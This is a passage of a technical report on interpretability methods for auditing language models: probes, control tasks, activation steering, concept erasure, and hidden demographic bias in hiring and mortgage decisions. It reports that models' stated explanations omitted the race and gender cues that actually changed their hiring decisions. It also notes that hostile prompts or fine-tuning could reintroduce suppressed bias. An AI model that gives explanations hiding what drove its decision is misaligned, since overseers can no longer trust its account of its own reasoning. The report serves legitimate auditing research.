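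Their third sign, that a probe trained on one model failed on a second, is less informative. Separately trained models arrange their dimensions differently, so even a probe for a real bias would probably fail on the other model.

The researchers then rewrote the prompts so that both versions contained a paragraph of guidance with the same number of tokens. The guidance said that earlier examples are often a reliable guide to the future in one version, and that they are not in the other. A probe could therefore no longer succeed by detecting that guidance was present. Average accuracy across layers was still 99.8% for judgement biases and 93.9% for social ones, which they took as evidence that the models represent the biases themselves.

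The new prompts fix the original fault, but they do not establish that conclusion. Average accuracy was 99.82% over 80 layers, a total shortfall of 14.4 percentage points, so even if the whole shortfall fell at layer 0, accuracy there was at least 85%. The paragraphs also still differ in wording. For example, only one of the judgement versions mentions "systematic errors", so the probe may have switched from detecting the advice to detecting its phrasing. The labels record what the prompt recommended, not whether the model's answer was biased. Steering with the learnt directions reduced biased answers, but worked only 1.6% better than steering with random ones.

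A stronger version would use many wordings of each kind of guidance, put negations on both sides, and test the probe on wordings left out of its training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes on Gemma 3 models to detect harmful requests. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on familiar data but identified only 7.5% to 34.2% of the requests in two unfamiliar collections.

Another useful test is how well a simple classifier does without the hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), probes seemed to predict whether a model's written conclusions were correct, with an AUC of 0.856, but a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, reached 0.870. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text.

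### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to read each word's part of speech from its hidden state. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can get them right only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

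On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. We learn little about ELMo from the network's extra 0.1 points of accuracy, because the network could learn almost any labelling. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

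Belinkov points out that this design suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences. The control has to match whatever a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than that of the shuffled-label probes by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. For the nurse applications, an auditor could give each template a random label and test whether a probe can learn those labels.

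Low selectivity does not always mean a bad probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective method compared. The paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that random labels make the hidden states irrelevant. A hidden state that clearly identifies its word makes even random labels easier to memorise.

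### Readable information may be unused

Even a selective probe may read information that the model never uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers removed properties such as part of speech from hidden states and found that some properties that probes could read easily mattered little to the model's predictions. In another, researchers trained models on data in which a property never varied and so could not help with the task, but probes could still read it. Likewise, an applicant's race may be readable at every layer of a model without affecting the model's decision.

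Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how a probe can settle on a direction that does almost nothing. They studied linear regression probes, which predict a number instead of a category. Along each main axis of variation in the hidden states, such a probe has the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the covariance between the hidden state's position on that axis and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the axis, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one axis has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4, and another has an accidental covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the accidental axis dominates. With $\lambda/n = 1$, they become 0.2 and 0.001.

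The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's birth years. The unpenalised probe read the year with a mean squared error of 0.067, compared with 0.251 for a penalised one. Part of that advantage is overfitting, since they fitted 4,096 weights to 8,000 examples and scored the probes on the same data. They then replaced one person's position along each probe's direction with another person's. Measured against the decade the model should then have predicted, its error was 13.7 with the unpenalised direction, the same as without any intervention, and 7.1 with the penalised direction.

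As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the covariance with the target, which for two groups of equal size is the difference in means. This helps explain why difference in means often works well for steering. But it is not necessarily the best choice, because the directions became less effective again when the penalty was too large.

### A checklist for someone else's probe

- Did the researchers vary the likeliest rival concept independently of the one they were looking for?
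- Do the labels record the truth, the model's answer, or only what the prompt contained?
- Is there enough of each label that always guessing the commonest one would score badly, and are there enough texts for the number of weights?
- Did the test use templates, topics and wordings that were absent from training?
- Did the researchers choose the token and layer before seeing the test results, and is accuracy already near perfect at the first layer?
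- How well does the probe do on random labels, and how well does a classifier do with only the visible text?
- Does moving hidden states along the direction change the output more than moving them along a random direction does?

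## Finding demographic bias when the outputs are equal

With a sound concept direction, an auditor can compare people who differ only in an attribute that should not matter. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) did this for competence in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* They call a model biased if a user's gender, race or income changes the model's estimate of the user's expertise, even when its answers stay the same.

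### An expertise score

They wrote one set of sentences in which the user sounds like an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another in which the user sounds like a novice. None of the sentences names a profession. The difference in means between the two sets, at a middle layer, is the expertise direction $e$. A prompt's expertise score is the projection of the hidden state $h$ at its last token:

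$$E = \frac{h \cdot e}{\|e\|}.$$

GPT-5 then wrote 100 work questions for each of 20 common occupations, ranging from questions an apprentice might ask to problems that occupy someone with 20 years' experience. After each question the researchers added a description of the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman", with or without an occupation. Three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B) answered every question five times, which gave 10,000 answers per group.

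Fuentes and Mueller compared the answers' reading levels, on the theory that a speaker simplifies for a listener who seems to know less. They averaged the scores from two standard formulas, which use sentence length, syllables per word and the share of words that fourth-grade pupils would not know.

Two checks suggest the direction tracks something like expertise. Adding it to the hidden states raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting it lowered the level. Stating an occupation that fitted the question also gave a higher score than stating an unrelated one, for nearly every occupation.

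### Which differences hold up

Race and gender changed the expertise scores, but several differences contradicted stereotypes. In Gemma-2-2B, White and Black users scored higher than Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2-9B, low-income, Black and Hispanic users had high scores, and White men scored considerably lower than other groups. The results therefore support the claim that irrelevant attributes affect the score, but not that these models consistently underrate the groups that people tend to underrate.

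The last sentence of the caption under the plots of both measures seems to contradict even the first claim. It reports no significant differences between gender and race groups, without naming a measure. It almost certainly describes reading level, which barely responded to race or gender, according to the accompanying discussion, while the expertise score did. Even for reading level, an appendix reports a small but consistent gap in favour of Asian users.

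Reading level is a narrow test of whether outputs are equal, because an answer can be condescending or omit a useful option without using shorter words. The researchers also capped every answer at 100 tokens. The test did detect income bias, which was visible in the models' answers, so finding it didn't require an internal test.

The expertise score may also change simply because the wording does. The last token comes directly after a word such as "woman" or "Hispanic", so its hidden state probably carries some information about that word, and almost any word may lie slightly along the expertise direction. Scores for harmless descriptions, such as being left-handed, would show how much change to expect from wording alone.

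In a second experiment, the models read 111 IT résumés, each under names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and answered whether to hire the candidate. Steering along the expertise direction changed how many they accepted:

| Model | Steered towards expertise | Not steered | Steered away from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
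| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the internal signals behind hiring differ between groups, but their appendix reports no significant group differences in expertise scores for this task. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the group averages ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The evidence for a hidden demographic difference comes from the work questions, not the résumés.

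Another doubt is that a direction that controls decisions under strong steering may have little effect at the values real candidates produce. Steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise cut its hiring rate by more than half, but without steering, its rejected candidates scored slightly higher on expertise than its accepted ones (0.17 against 0.16). That comparison rests on 21 rejections out of 444, so the reversal itself may mean little.

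Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama-3-8B relies more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. They computed directions for several such qualities, and most of these directions have high cosine similarities with one another. The expertise direction may therefore partly measure a generally good impression of the candidate.

### Equal approvals for mortgages

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England studied mortgage approval, where equal treatment is easier to define. They asked Gemma-3-12B, a 48-layer open model from Google, to approve or deny mortgages. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that matched in credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. One application in each pair had a name that Americans tend to associate with White people, and the other had a name they tend to associate with Black people.

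The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It made different decisions within only 22 pairs, favouring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10 (p = 0.83). So few disagreements rule out an overall gap of more than about 0.8 percentage points on applications like these. The model's margin between approving and denying was also about equal for the two groups.

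Tripathy and Buckmann then took the hidden states at the last token of each application, subtracted that of the White-named version from that of the Black-named version, and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of the resulting vector rose from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it at the end as a fail-safe.

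The lengths alone do not establish that. Hidden states tend to grow as layers add to them, and the difference vector was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it grew roughly in proportion to them. The final drop may also be an effect of scale, because Gemma-3 rescales its hidden state after the last layer and common software returns the rescaled version. If the model were removing the racial difference at that point, the cosine similarity between the two states in a pair should rise, but it fell slightly.

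Such a difference is also not a bias in itself, since any model that can read names has to represent them differently. Tripathy and Buckmann used steering to test whether the difference can affect the decision.

### Turning up the difference

For this they took 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 White-named and 31 Black-named applications. They multiplied the difference vector by between 5 and 40 and added it to the hidden states of the 32 approved White-named applications. At a strength of 40, steering in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all 32 approvals into denials. Steering in early or late layers had little effect.

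The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect. Steering denied Black-named applications towards the White average turned few into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a directional bias that an output test cannot reveal. But the two interventions differ in the starting decision as well as the direction of steering. The model denied most applications, and many may have been so far below the approval threshold that moderate steering could not have changed the decision. Approved Black-named applications are a fairer comparison, and these were also harder to flip. This is better evidence that the direction of steering mattered and not just its size, although changes in the decision margin would be more informative than counts of flips.

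The pattern also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering was most effective on decisions about Black-named applications, the opposite of Gemma-3. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable flips, and at the layers most sensitive to it, the model put less than half its probability on the two permitted answers. The Llama results can't be used to judge the model's fairness, because it was no longer making mortgage decisions at that point.

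The difference vector was longest in the late layers, but steering there had the least effect. To test whether these late vectors were only accumulated noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took the ones from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. This suggests that the late vectors contain something the middle layers respond to. It does not show that the late signal is purer or more relevant, because the late vector is much longer, and adding it at strength 10 may change the activations more than adding layer 24's own vector at strength 40.

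Their placebo tests have a similar limitation. They repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group, and found much shorter difference vectors that flipped far fewer decisions. The shorter vectors are good evidence that the original one reflects a consistent difference between the two groups of names, and not just the fact that any two names differ. The missing flips are weaker evidence, because a shorter vector multiplied by the same number is also a weaker push. Placebo vectors stretched to the same length would have settled whether the racial direction was special. (Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the difference to individual features with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many separate features.)

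### Bias that appears in a realistic setting

A model that treats groups equally in one setting may not do so in another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models IT résumés under Black- or White-associated names, along with instructions not to discriminate. With a plain prompt, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points in four open models. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta.

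Every gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a separate hiring study in which models also rated women and people of colour above White men. The gap persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, an obvious possible cause. It disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models for an explanation before the answer, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the strongest tenth of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

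A more realistic output test was enough to find this bias. Karvonen and Marks looked inside the models in order to repair it. They calculated race and gender directions by difference in means, using a separate set of simple, synthetic decisions. During each run they then moved every hidden state to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Here $u$ is the unit-length direction and $b$ is the midpoint. Suppose Black applicants average 3 along the race direction and White applicants average 7. The edit sets every state's value to 5, so the direction no longer distinguishes the groups. The researchers applied the edit at every token in every layer. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every scenario, and usually below 1.

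This is stronger evidence that a model uses information about race than the mortgage steering was, because Karvonen and Marks removed an existing difference, while Tripathy and Buckmann added an exaggerated one. The edit also worked when résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black or a mostly White college. The directions came from a different dataset, so they seem to capture more than names. Gonen and Goldberg had found that proxies for gender survived a similar repair to word embeddings, but this edit still worked with a proxy for race.

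The edit had side effects. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but raising the lower group's rate to close a 12-point gap would lift the overall average by only 6 points, so the edit must have changed something else as well. The same model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 for the other three models.

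Readers of *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a post about the study, fairly criticized the prompts for containing almost nothing about the job itself and the researchers for not comparing their edit with fine-tuning. The post's author accepted both criticisms.

An internal warning before the bias appeared would have been more useful to an auditor than a repair afterwards. Karvonen and Marks looked for such a warning in models that seemed fair under the plain prompt. Models whose answers were influenced by more features related to race or gender seemed to become more biased under realistic prompts. But they had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they could not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail. They treat the result as a direction for future research.

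Shrinking an internal difference does not always make outputs fairer. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested models that recommend books, films and games, changing only a statement such as "The user is a woman". Across six families of open models, the size of the change in the hidden states correlated only weakly with the change in the recommendations, rarely above 0.22. Steering reduced the internal change by up to a factor of eight, but the recommendations then differed more in every condition tested.

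Part of the explanation may be that Lu and colleagues measured the overall distance between hidden states, which also reflects harmless information such as the word "woman" itself. Karvonen and Marks edited particular directions and judged success by the model's decisions. The conflicting results are a reason to repeat the output test after any internal repair.

### Natural size and amplified size

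The main objection to the mortgage experiment is that steering shows what a difference in the hidden state can do when amplified, not what it does at its natural size. At layer 24, the difference vector is about 1% of the size of the hidden state, so 40 copies amount to about 40%, which is far more than any real applicant's name would add. Replacing a White-associated name with a Black-associated one adds one copy on average, and doing so changed the decision in only 22 of 1,500 pairs. The output test therefore already measured the difference at its natural size, and it found no consistent effect.

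In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how much the amplification matters. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They gave a Qwen model and a Llama model prompts with scrambled examples, then tried to restore the right answer by adding the function vector at one layer. For comparison, they patched in the hidden states from correct prompts at that layer and all later ones.

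At full strength, the function vectors produced 54% of the comparison effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the correct and scrambled prompts. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to natural size, the effects fell to 0.7% and 1.7%.

The researchers also tried other directions at the same length as the full vectors. In Llama, none of four alternatives worked nearly as well as the intended vector. In Qwen, three of the four worked better than the intended vector, and the fourth, a random direction, was clearly weaker. Successful steering in Qwen was therefore poor evidence that the direction had the meaning its builders intended. The researchers chose these single tasks and layers because steering worked well there, so the exact multiples will not carry over to mortgages, but tests on mortgages still need controls of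 equal length.

Information may still matter to a model even if an intervention of natural size fails to change the output. A model may spread information over several layers or tokens, so changing one of them is not enough. When Shih and colleagues replaced the hidden state at one layer with the real one from a correct prompt, the replacement had almost no effect, but replacing it at all later layers as well restored the right answer every time.

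A small edit can work if it is made in the right place. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a changing state and write it down after every move. They then changed the internal value of one written state by about as much as two values naturally differ, leaving the text the same. The model worked out the next state from the altered value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random edits of the same kind had the intended effect in about 2% of cases.

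Steering can also mislead by creating hidden states that the model never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such states after several common interventions, including ones based on differences in means. Some are harmless because they don't change what later layers compute. Others activate pathways that are normally dormant, so the output may seem to confirm the hypothesis for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. A result from an unnatural state is acceptable evidence that someone could manipulate the model, but poor evidence of how the model handles ordinary applications.

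Tripathy and Buckmann rely mainly on the first kind of claim. They argue that the model achieves equal outcomes by suppressing racial information rather than eliminating it, so the suppression could be undone. In support, they report that suitable prompts and light fine-tuning could make the model's decisions biased. Fuentes and Mueller similarly suggest, without testing it, that hostile prompts and fine-tuning could bring back hidden biases, since these have brought back other behaviour that training had removed.

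These replies justify treating a steerable racial difference as a possible vulnerability, but they do not show that it affects anyone's application now. This matters for policy because Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require developers to show that injecting demographic vectors does not systematically change decisions. Almost any model could fail such a rule if it set no limit on the size of the injection, since a large enough injection will usually disrupt the output somehow.

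An auditor can make the test more informative by swapping only the suspected component between the two applications in a pair, without rescaling it and over several layers if necessary. Recording the margin between the scores for "approve" and "deny" would reveal effects too small to change the decision. Swaps along random directions of equal length would serve as a control.

### Whether a steering vector is reliable

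Braun notes that a vector may steer well on average but do nothing to some inputs and push others the wrong way. He tested vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering worked more reliably when the differences within individual training pairs pointed in similar directions.

Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the average. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarities are only 0.32, so the average describes neither pair well. An auditor can calculate this agreement before steering the model. Braun found that how well the two groups of examples separate along the vector also predicts whether steering will succeed.

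However, a direction that changes a model's decisions is not necessarily the only one that does. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well. Two auditors could therefore find different "race directions" that both change decisions, without establishing which one, if any, the model normally uses.

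A vector may also depend on the format of the prompts that produced it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one example, the vectors were meant to make Llama 3.1 70B give the opposite of "salty". The vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because brackets had marked the options in those prompts.

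Differences between matched applications should be less affected by this problem, because the shared format mostly cancels out. The directions Karvonen and Marks found using short synthetic scenarios also worked on real résumés. But they cite earlier work in which a similar edit removed about half of a model's racial bias and generalised poorly to other prompt templates. An auditor who finds a race direction with yes-or-no questions should test it again on scores or written assessments before relying on it there.

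## Measuring whether two concepts have merged

To test whether two concepts have merged, the auditor needs a direction for each. In the nursing applications, for example, a model might merge being qualified with sounding confident. Let $a$ be the direction for "qualified" and $b$ the direction for "confident", both of length 1. The auditor estimates both directions from crossed texts.

### Four measurements

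The easiest measure to compute is cosine similarity, which is $a \cdot b$ for directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1. If it is 0.64, moving a hidden state one unit along the "qualified" direction raises its projection onto the "confident" direction by 0.64. But the part of either direction perpendicular to the other has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.64^2} = 0.77$, so later layers could still distinguish the two concepts.

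The auditor can also correlate the two readings across the crossed texts:

$$r = \text{corr}(h \cdot a,\; h \cdot b).$$

Licences and confidence are unrelated in these texts, so a correlation between their readings must come from the model or from a third property, such as length, that affects both. The size of this correlation is not directly comparable with the cosine between the two concepts' directions. If only the two concepts vary, and each moves the hidden state equally far along its own direction, a cosine of $c$ produces a correlation of $2c/(1 + c^2)$, so a cosine of 0.64 produces a correlation of 0.91.

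Cross-steering tests whether the overlap affects what the model does. The auditor adds $\alpha a$ to the hidden states and compares the change in the model's answers about confidence, $y_B$, with the change in its answers about qualifications, $y_A$:

$$S_{A \to B} = \frac{y_B(h + \alpha a) - y_B(h)}{y_A(h + \alpha a) - y_A(h)}.$$

If the model's rating of the applicant's qualifications rises by 3 points and its rating of their confidence by 1.5, the spillover is 0.5. The auditor should take these readings from the output or a later layer, because projecting onto $b$ at the steered layer would only reproduce the cosine. Spillover can differ depending on which of the two concepts is steered, whereas the cosine is the same either way.

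The fourth measurement erases one concept and tests how well a new probe can read the other:

$$D_{A \to B} = \text{accuracy}_B(h) - \text{accuracy}_B(h'), \qquad h' = h - (h \cdot a)\,a.$$

This test can miss a large overlap, so a small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that two concepts are separate. Suppose the averages for confident and hesitant applications are 4 standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction. If the cosine between the confidence and "qualified" directions is 0.64, erasing "qualified" reduces the gap to 3.07 standard deviations, and the best linear probe's accuracy falls only from 97.7% to 93.8%.

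### What counts as a high cosine

Cosines between related concepts are a better baseline than chance for judging whether two concepts have merged. By the formula in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.1 is far above chance. But directions estimated from similar texts in one model may exceed chance because they share features unrelated to either concept. If "qualified" has a cosine of about 0.6 with "friendly", "punctual" and "well written", then a cosine of 0.64 with "confident" probably reflects a general good impression.

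Estimation error also limits how high the cosine between two estimated directions can be. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated one refusal direction 100 times, each from a small random sample, and the estimates had an average cosine of 0.96 with a reference direction, close to the maximum of 1. With noisier data, the limit can be much lower. If each estimate had a cosine of only 0.5 with the true direction, and their errors were unrelated, two estimates of the same concept would have a cosine of about 0.25. An auditor should therefore estimate each direction twice, on separate texts, before concluding from a low cosine that two concepts are separate.

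### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

For concepts that need several directions, such as profession, *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, by Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, extends the erasure test to the subspace that those directions span. It uses four scores:

- **Retention** is a probe's accuracy at reading the concept from inside its subspace.
- **Leakage** is a probe's accuracy at reading the concept from what remains after erasing the subspace.
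- **Purity** is a probe's error rate at reading a second concept from inside the subspace.
- **Interference** is a probe's error rate at reading the second concept after erasing the subspace.

A well-contained concept has high retention and low leakage. If it is also separate from the second concept, its subspace has high purity and low interference.

The researchers applied these scores to BERT, an older language model, using short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. They found each subspace on one set of texts, trained the probes on another and tested them on a third. The table compares the scores, as percentages, for two ways of finding the subspace, logistic regression and LEACE.

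| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Ideal score | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession | Ideal score | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

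(The ideal scores come from probes on the full hidden states and from always guessing the commonest label. A small subspace can slightly beat the full states because its probe overfits less.)

Erasing the LEACE version of the profession subspace raises the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. If we tested only the gender subspace, the two concepts would look separate, because a probe there predicts profession no better than guessing and erasing the subspace barely affects profession. A single gender direction has little room for information about 28 professions, but the larger profession subspace can easily include some information about gender. Auditors should therefore test each concept's subspace for information about the other.

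The overlap still doesn't establish that BERT merges the concepts. Nurses are more likely than surgeons to be women, so a person's profession predicts their gender better than chance. A model that kept the two concepts separate would therefore show some of the same impurity on natural biographies. Balancing the genders within each profession would rule out this explanation.

Comparisons also need subspaces of similar size, because a large enough subspace contains almost any concept along with unrelated information. When Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater enlarged the subspace for speaker identity in a speech model from 40 to 700 of the 768 dimensions, leakage fell from 39.7% to 3.7%, but purity with respect to speech sounds also fell, from 89.0% to 13.9%.

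### Two subspaces for one concept

Logistic regression and LEACE retain gender equally well, but their leakage scores are very different. After the researchers erased the logistic regression subspace, a new probe could still predict gender with 98.7% accuracy. BERT's hidden states evidently hold redundant information about gender, and the first probe used only part of it.

Redundancy can also make two methods disagree about an angle, even if the probe hasn't learned to cancel out something like length. Suppose gender adds equally to two numbers in the hidden state, but the second number is much noisier. A probe will rely almost entirely on the first number, so its direction will be close to (1, 0), while the difference in means is (1, 1). If profession has the direction (0, 1), its cosine with gender is about 0 using the probe and 0.71 using the difference in means. An angle is informative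 about the whole concept only if the estimated subspace has low leakage.

LEACE gets low leakage by starting from the covariance between the hidden states and the concept's labels. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives its formula, which in this report's notation is

$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2} (h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Reading from right to left, the method centres the state and rescales the space so that states vary equally in every direction. $P$ then picks out the part that covaries with the concept. Finally, the method undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. No linear probe can then predict the concept better, on average, than one that ignores the hidden state. Among all edits of this kind with that guarantee, LEACE changes the states least.

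*MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing the difference in means is the same as LEACE when the states have zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variation. On other data, it still removes the covariance with a concept that has two values, but may distort the states more than necessary. In the BERT experiment, an equivalent method for gender also had 58.6% leakage.

The guarantee covers only the texts used to fit the eraser. On new texts, gender leakage was 5 points above guessing, and rose to 68.5% in versions of BERT fine-tuned to classify professions. The guarantee also holds only for linear probes. If one group's states lie at −1 and 1 and the other's at 0, both groups average 0, but a nonlinear probe can separate them perfectly.

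### Why raw angles can mislead

A model chooses its next token by multiplying its final hidden state by an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that these vectors could be different without changing any output. Multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final hidden state by the inverse of its transpose, and all the probabilities stay the same. The angles do not. For example, the matrix

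$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

leaves the direction (1, 0) where it was but moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), so their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no obvious reason to treat either angle as the true one.

Their solution is to choose a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary freely are perpendicular. Language and gender are such a pair, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The researchers assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its position on one such concept is independent of its position on the other. This narrows the choice to a family of measures, and they use the simplest one, the causal inner product:

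$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the output vector of a random token. In the toy case, if the original output vectors varied equally and independently in both dimensions, then after the change

$$\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0, as it was before the change.

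Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B, using word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Ordinary cosines between concept directions separated unrelated concepts fairly well, except that the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many of them. The causal inner product greatly reduced that overlap. In Gemma-2B, only cosines computed with the causal inner product reflected meaning.

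However, this rescaling tends to make almost everything look perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* applied it to joy and sadness, which as opposites should have a negative cosine, and found them nearly perpendicular. It found the same for categories of random words, such as "toaster" and "penguin", and for concepts built from random, untrained output vectors. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are separate. Pairs that still overlap after rescaling are more informative. *When Language Representations Interact* applied the rescaling to 28 contrasts between languages in three models, and found that the remaining overlaps reflected similarities between the languages. But some overlap comes from how the contrasts are defined. English-to-French and French-to-German both include French, so their cosine would be −0.5 even if the three languages had perpendicular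 vectors of equal length.

Park and colleagues derived the causal inner product for output vectors and did not study the middle layers, where auditors usually look for concepts. It also requires pairs of single-token words, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that concepts such as truthfulness have no such pairs. At a middle layer, an auditor can rescale by the covariance of the hidden states, as LEACE does, but the angles will then depend partly on which texts the auditor sampled.

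### Predicting spillover between emotions

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tested whether the distance between concepts predicts cross-steering. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. They used these ratings to build a map in which similar points in the stories lie close together, then measured the distances between emotions on that map.

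Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Across pairs of emotions, distance on the map correlated with spillover at 0.65, which accounts for about 42% of the variation. The correlation was 0.42 for genres, and distance did not predict spillover for a set of arbitrary concepts such as animals and magic. An auditor could use such a map to choose which pairs to test, but would still need to test them.

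The map is built from the model's answers, so these predictions did not require hidden states. The distances between emotions in this map correlated strongly (0.92) with those in a map built from hidden states.

The study also shows that cross-steering can give a false negative. Steering with a probe's direction at one layer had no lasting effect because later layers cancelled it, so Bigelow and colleagues had to steer across seven layers. Steering with the difference in means worked at one layer and caused less spillover than the probes, but its maximum effect on the intended emotion was also smaller. Dividing the spillover by the effect on the intended concept, as in the formula for $S_{A \to B}$, makes these methods easier to compare.

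### Harmfulness and refusal

Two concepts can also look merged in a model's outputs when the model represents them separately in its hidden states. Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so an output test can't easily show whether the models represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

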